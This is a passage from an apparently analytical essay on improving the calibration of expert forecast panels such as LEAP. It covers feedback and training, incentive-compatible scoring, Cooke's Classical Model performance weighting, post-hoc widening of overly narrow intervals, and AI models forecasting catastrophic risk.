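That makes her interval 19% wider. At this pace she would need about 30 years to reach 80% of the true figure. If she were as sure as 100 years of data would justify, the first year would widen her interval by only 4%.

A panel that asks several questions in every wave can give panelists feedback on more than one interval a year. Its organisers could show each panelist a running count, such as "11 of your 20 intervals contained the outcome", which is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single miss. But panelists will learn little from the count if one unexpected event caused most of the misses.

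### Training and discussion

Training has a mixed record. It may partly explain why the auditors mentioned earlier did so well. But in a 1969 report on training people to judge probabilities, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found that twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% intervals as inside. They thought telling everyone to widen their ranges wasn't enough, because the errors varied so much between people and between questions.

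Letting experts discuss their answers is another option. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had experts forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The experts answered alone, saw the other answers, discussed them by email and then gave a second private answer. Discussion and feedback improved the final judgements. A large panel could do this for a few questions per wave, but it would make the experts' errors more alike and take more of their time.

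### Paying for accuracy

LEAP ties prizes to pinball loss, which gives panelists a reason to think hard and answer honestly. The prizes can't do much to correct a panelist whose honest interval is too narrow.

The way organisers turn losses into money can also spoil the incentive. Suppose 100 panelists share the same beliefs about some percentage. Their quartiles are 40, 50 and 60, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve. The organisers give one prize to whoever has the lowest loss and split it if there is a tie. If all of them answer honestly, each can expect 1% of the prize. Now suppose one of them games the contest while the rest stay honest:

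| Her answers | When she wins | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 (honest) | Always ties | 1% share |
| 50, 50, 50 | Outcome between 45 and 55 | 26% |
| 50, 60, 70 | Outcome above 55 | 37% |

Both dishonest answers raise her expected loss but make her far more likely to win, and one of them claims complete certainty, the fault the organisers want to correct. Ranking people on their total over many questions reduces the temptation to answer dishonestly but doesn't remove it. A better scheme pays each panelist an amount that falls linearly as her own loss rises, whatever the others do. A lottery also works if her chance of winning falls linearly with her loss and doesn't depend on the others.

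*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) raises a deeper objection to such scores, which is that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. In one of its examples, outcomes are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, treating 30% of the outcomes as impossible. Another spreads hers evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, treating 60% as impossible. Both get the same average on a standard score that amounts to averaging pinball loss over every quantile. Cooke is right that such a score can't show that an expert is well calibrated, but it can still be a good basis for payment.

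#### Questions that resolve in 2040

When a question won't resolve until 2040, organisers can still reward panelists this year by splitting them at random into two groups and rewarding each member for predicting the other group's answers. If a panelist expects the others to interpret the evidence as she does, her best prediction of their answer is her own honest forecast. But if she knows something they don't, she earns more by leaving it out of her forecast.

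This scheme can reward panelists for giving intervals that are too narrow. In LEAP's question about work hours, the experts' central answers had a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points, but the median of 100 answers would vary by only about 1.9 points from one random group to another. A panelist who knew the panel well and expected the organisers to score her interval against that median should therefore give a 50% interval less than 3 points wide, even though the median expert's real uncertainty ran from 9% to 28%. Organisers can avoid this by scoring her 25th percentile against the other group's 25th percentiles, and likewise for her other percentiles.

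Even then, members are rewarded for matching the panel. If the whole panel is overprecise, the members who predict its overprecision most accurately will earn the most. Organisers can measure how much this harms calibration on questions that resolve within a year by paying a random half of the panel for matching other panelists and the other half for matching the outcome, then comparing the two groups' hit rates.

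### Giving more weight to better forecasters

If panelists won't change, the analyst can give more weight to those who are already calibrated. Cooke's Classical Model is the best-known way to do this. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer seed questions about future events in the same field, such as a vaccination rate due for publication the following month. They recommend at least 15 seed questions, while the original advice was to use eight to ten.

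Suppose the experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analyst then works through four steps:

1. Count where the true answers fell. A calibrated expert expects 5% of them below her 5th percentile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95th percentile, and 5% above. Call these expected shares *p* and the observed shares *s*.
2. Calculate 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by chance.
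3. Calculate an information score, which rewards narrow distributions. For each question it is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that each of the expert's four segments takes up. That range covers every expert's answers, with a margin at each end. The analyst averages the results over the questions.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

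The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. For example, suppose there are three experts (A, B and C), ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. On a typical question with a range from 0 to 100, A and B answer 20, 40 and 60, while C answers 10, 20 and 30.

| Expert | True answers in each segment | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
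| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 68% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 32% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.19 | 0.002 | 0% |

C's intervals are half as wide as the others', which only doubles the information score, while the six misses divide the calibration score by several hundred. The scoring is designed so that calibration dominates. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the best and worst calibration scores within a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

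The method is less convincing when it separates good experts from each other. The counts for A and B come from an example by Hanea and Nane in which two experts give the same 90% intervals and differ only in that four of B's medians are exactly right. The model counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it, so B loses more than half the score because of four perfect estimates. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't read much into differences between reasonably good scores, but the weights depend on those differences, and here they give A twice as much influence as B.

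#### Do the weights work on new questions?

Cooke reports on 58 studies between 2006 and 2021, with 615 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 53 studies, and on calibration alone in 45. But these comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights.

A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Robert Clemen raised this issue in a 2008 comment on the method, and it has been central to the debate since. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a 2014 test of this kind by Eggstaff and colleagues, covering 62 studies, and concludes that performance weights are worthwhile. Cooke says that the most recent analysis rules out chance as an explanation for the difference between the two methods. He also lists problems with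 the test. It can't include the step in which analysts choose the cut-off that gives the best combined score, so it doesn't quite test the version they normally use. Dividing ten or so seed questions also leaves very few for setting the weights or testing them.

Cooke and his colleagues therefore tested instead whether the experts really differ. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times and compared the real panel's scores with those of the shuffled ones. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have averaged the 50th percentile of the shuffled ones. For average calibration, they averaged about the 76th. Cooke estimates that luck could still fully explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. The results are good evidence that some experts are better than others, but weaker evidence that ten questions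 are enough to identify them.

For central estimates, most of the gain may come from combining the experts' full distributions rather than from weighting them by performance. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that taking the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions improved on a simple average of their medians by 46%. Weighting the distributions by performance raised the improvement to 65%.

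#### The reef experts again

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Fifty-eight people in eight groups had answered 13 questions about future monitoring results, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find. The researchers used all 13 as seed questions, so they too tested the weights on the same data they were calculated from.

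Performance weights barely changed calibration. For the typical group, 90% intervals contained about 85% of the outcomes with either equal or performance weights, compared with 77% when the researchers averaged quantiles instead of distributions. Performance weights did make the intervals narrower, by about a tenth of the range of all the answers. Hemming and colleagues call this improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

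A technical detail can also look like overconfidence, as it did on two of the questions. The answers were counts, and some experts gave zero as their lower bound. Because the model requires three different percentiles, the researchers replaced those zeros with 0.00001, so an outcome of zero counted as a miss. Correcting for this raised typical coverage to 90% for most of the methods that average distributions.

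A standing panel can use its own short-term questions as seed questions once they resolve. For LEAP, though, many of these would concern AI test scores, and the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. One unexpectedly good AI model could push the outcomes of ten questions above a panelist's upper bounds at once. The formula would then exclude careful panelists and base the 2040 forecast on those who had been most optimistic about 2026.

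### Widening the intervals afterwards

An analyst can also leave the panelists and their weights alone and stretch the intervals. Suppose a panel's 80% intervals have contained 55% of outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the median forecast, 55% of outcomes lie within 0.755 standard deviations of it, and 80% lie within 1.28. The analyst should therefore multiply the distance from the median to each bound by

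1.28 / 0.755 ≈ 1.7

An interval from 20 to 40 around a median of 30 becomes 13 to 47.

The alternative does not assume a bell curve. For each past forecast, the analyst divides the distance from the median to the outcome by the distance from the median to the bound on that side. A ratio of 1 or less means the outcome fell within the interval. With 20 past forecasts, multiplying the distances from median to bound by the 16th-smallest ratio would have covered 80% of the outcomes. That factor is slightly too small for the next forecast. If the new outcome resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the order, so the 16th-smallest ratio covers it with a probability of only 16/21, or 76%. Using the 17th-smallest raises the probability to 81%.

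The second method is safer in the tails. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in a large collection of expert forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that huge misses are much more common than under a bell curve. Starting again from 55% coverage, the factor is 2.0 under a fat-tailed curve (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom) instead of 1.7, and for a 95% interval it is 4.6 instead of 2.6. But an analyst with 20 past outcomes has hardly any evidence about the most extreme 5%, so she will still have to assume some curve for intervals that wide.

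Neither method helps when a bound equals the median. If a panelist answers 19%, 19% and 40%, the lower side of the interval has zero width, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

#### Panelists who widen first

Both factors describe how panelists behaved in the past. If panelists learn that the analyst widens their intervals by a factor of 1.7, they may start widening them by the same factor themselves. She would then be widening intervals that were already right, and their coverage would rise to about 97%. Other panelists may give narrower ranges so that the published interval ends up as wide as they want.

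The statistician Andrew Gelman knew that people's ranges are too narrow, but he couldn't tell how far he had already allowed for this in his own. In 2025 he proposed that the forecaster first write down a reasonable range, without thinking hard about its probability, and only then widen it. Gelman assumed that such a range would behave like Alpert and Raiffa's 50% intervals and contain the truth a third of the time, which calls for widening it by a factor of about 1.5. For quantities that can't be negative, he widens the range on a logarithmic scale.

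Gelman tried the method on the number of yards the American football player Tom Brady had thrown in his career. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000. The middle on a ratio scale is about 45,000, and each end differs from it by a factor of 2.24. Raising that factor to the power of 1.5 gives 3.34, which widens the range to roughly 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which the first range already contained. Gelman acknowledged that one example can't test the method.

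A panel can keep the original and widened ranges separate in the same way. Its organisers should keep asking for ranges in the same words, score and pay panelists on the ranges they gave, and publish the widened ranges separately. They should also recalculate the widening factor as outcomes arrive, in case panelists have started to adjust their ranges.

#### Questions unlike the old ones

A factor can also fail when nobody is trying to anticipate it. Based on the finance chiefs' record up to early 2011, the right factor was about 2.7, but Boutros and colleagues found that coverage then fell to only 24%, even though the survey's question hadn't changed. On the same bell-curve assumption, the old factor would have raised the later intervals' coverage to about 59%, a big improvement but still 21 points short of the 80% target.

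The questions on a technology panel do change. A factor that LEAP's analysts estimate from one-year forecasts of test scores may be wrong for drug sales in 2040, and they won't find out for more than a decade. They could at least estimate separate factors for short and long horizons, and treat any factor taken from a shorter horizon as a minimum. Panelists differ a lot, but ten or 20 outcomes per person are too few to estimate a separate factor for each. A sensible compromise is to start everyone at the panel's factor and adjust each person's a little as her own record grows.

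### Forecasters that don't tire

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, in which AI models forecast the chance of catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses four of the highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities and publishes the median of their answers. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web itself and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.

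The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents forecasts by AI models as a supplement to human panels. The models produce new forecasts every week and can cover many outcomes and dates without fatigue or dropout. However, the institute will replace models as better ones appear, which again makes it hard to tell whether forecasts changed because the models were replaced or because the same models revised them.

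The models' answers can differ a good deal from the experts'. AIRO put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, while LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier. The individual estimates from AIRO's four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Four models are also a very small panel, and because they came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, they may well make similar mistakes.

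The case for trusting them rests mainly on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, on which the institute says an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. ForecastBench scores probabilities for yes-or-no events. A model could do well on it and still give 80% intervals that are far too narrow, since people's calibration can differ widely between the two tasks.

AIRO collects a few quantiles. On 10 September 2026, the models forecast the top score on Epoch AI's index six months later. Their median was 176, and each model also gave a 75th percentile, which the institute used to ask how much the risk of catastrophe would rise if progress were faster. Anyone can check those numbers against the result in March 2027. If the question were repeated weekly, the six-month forecast periods would overlap so much that a year would contain only about two separate tests.

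A better test would give the models and a human panel the same short-term questions, ask both for the same five percentiles, and count how many outcomes fall inside each group's intervals. The models could also answer each question in several formats, in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers, which no human panelist could do. The questions would have to be about future events, since a model with web access can look up past ones.
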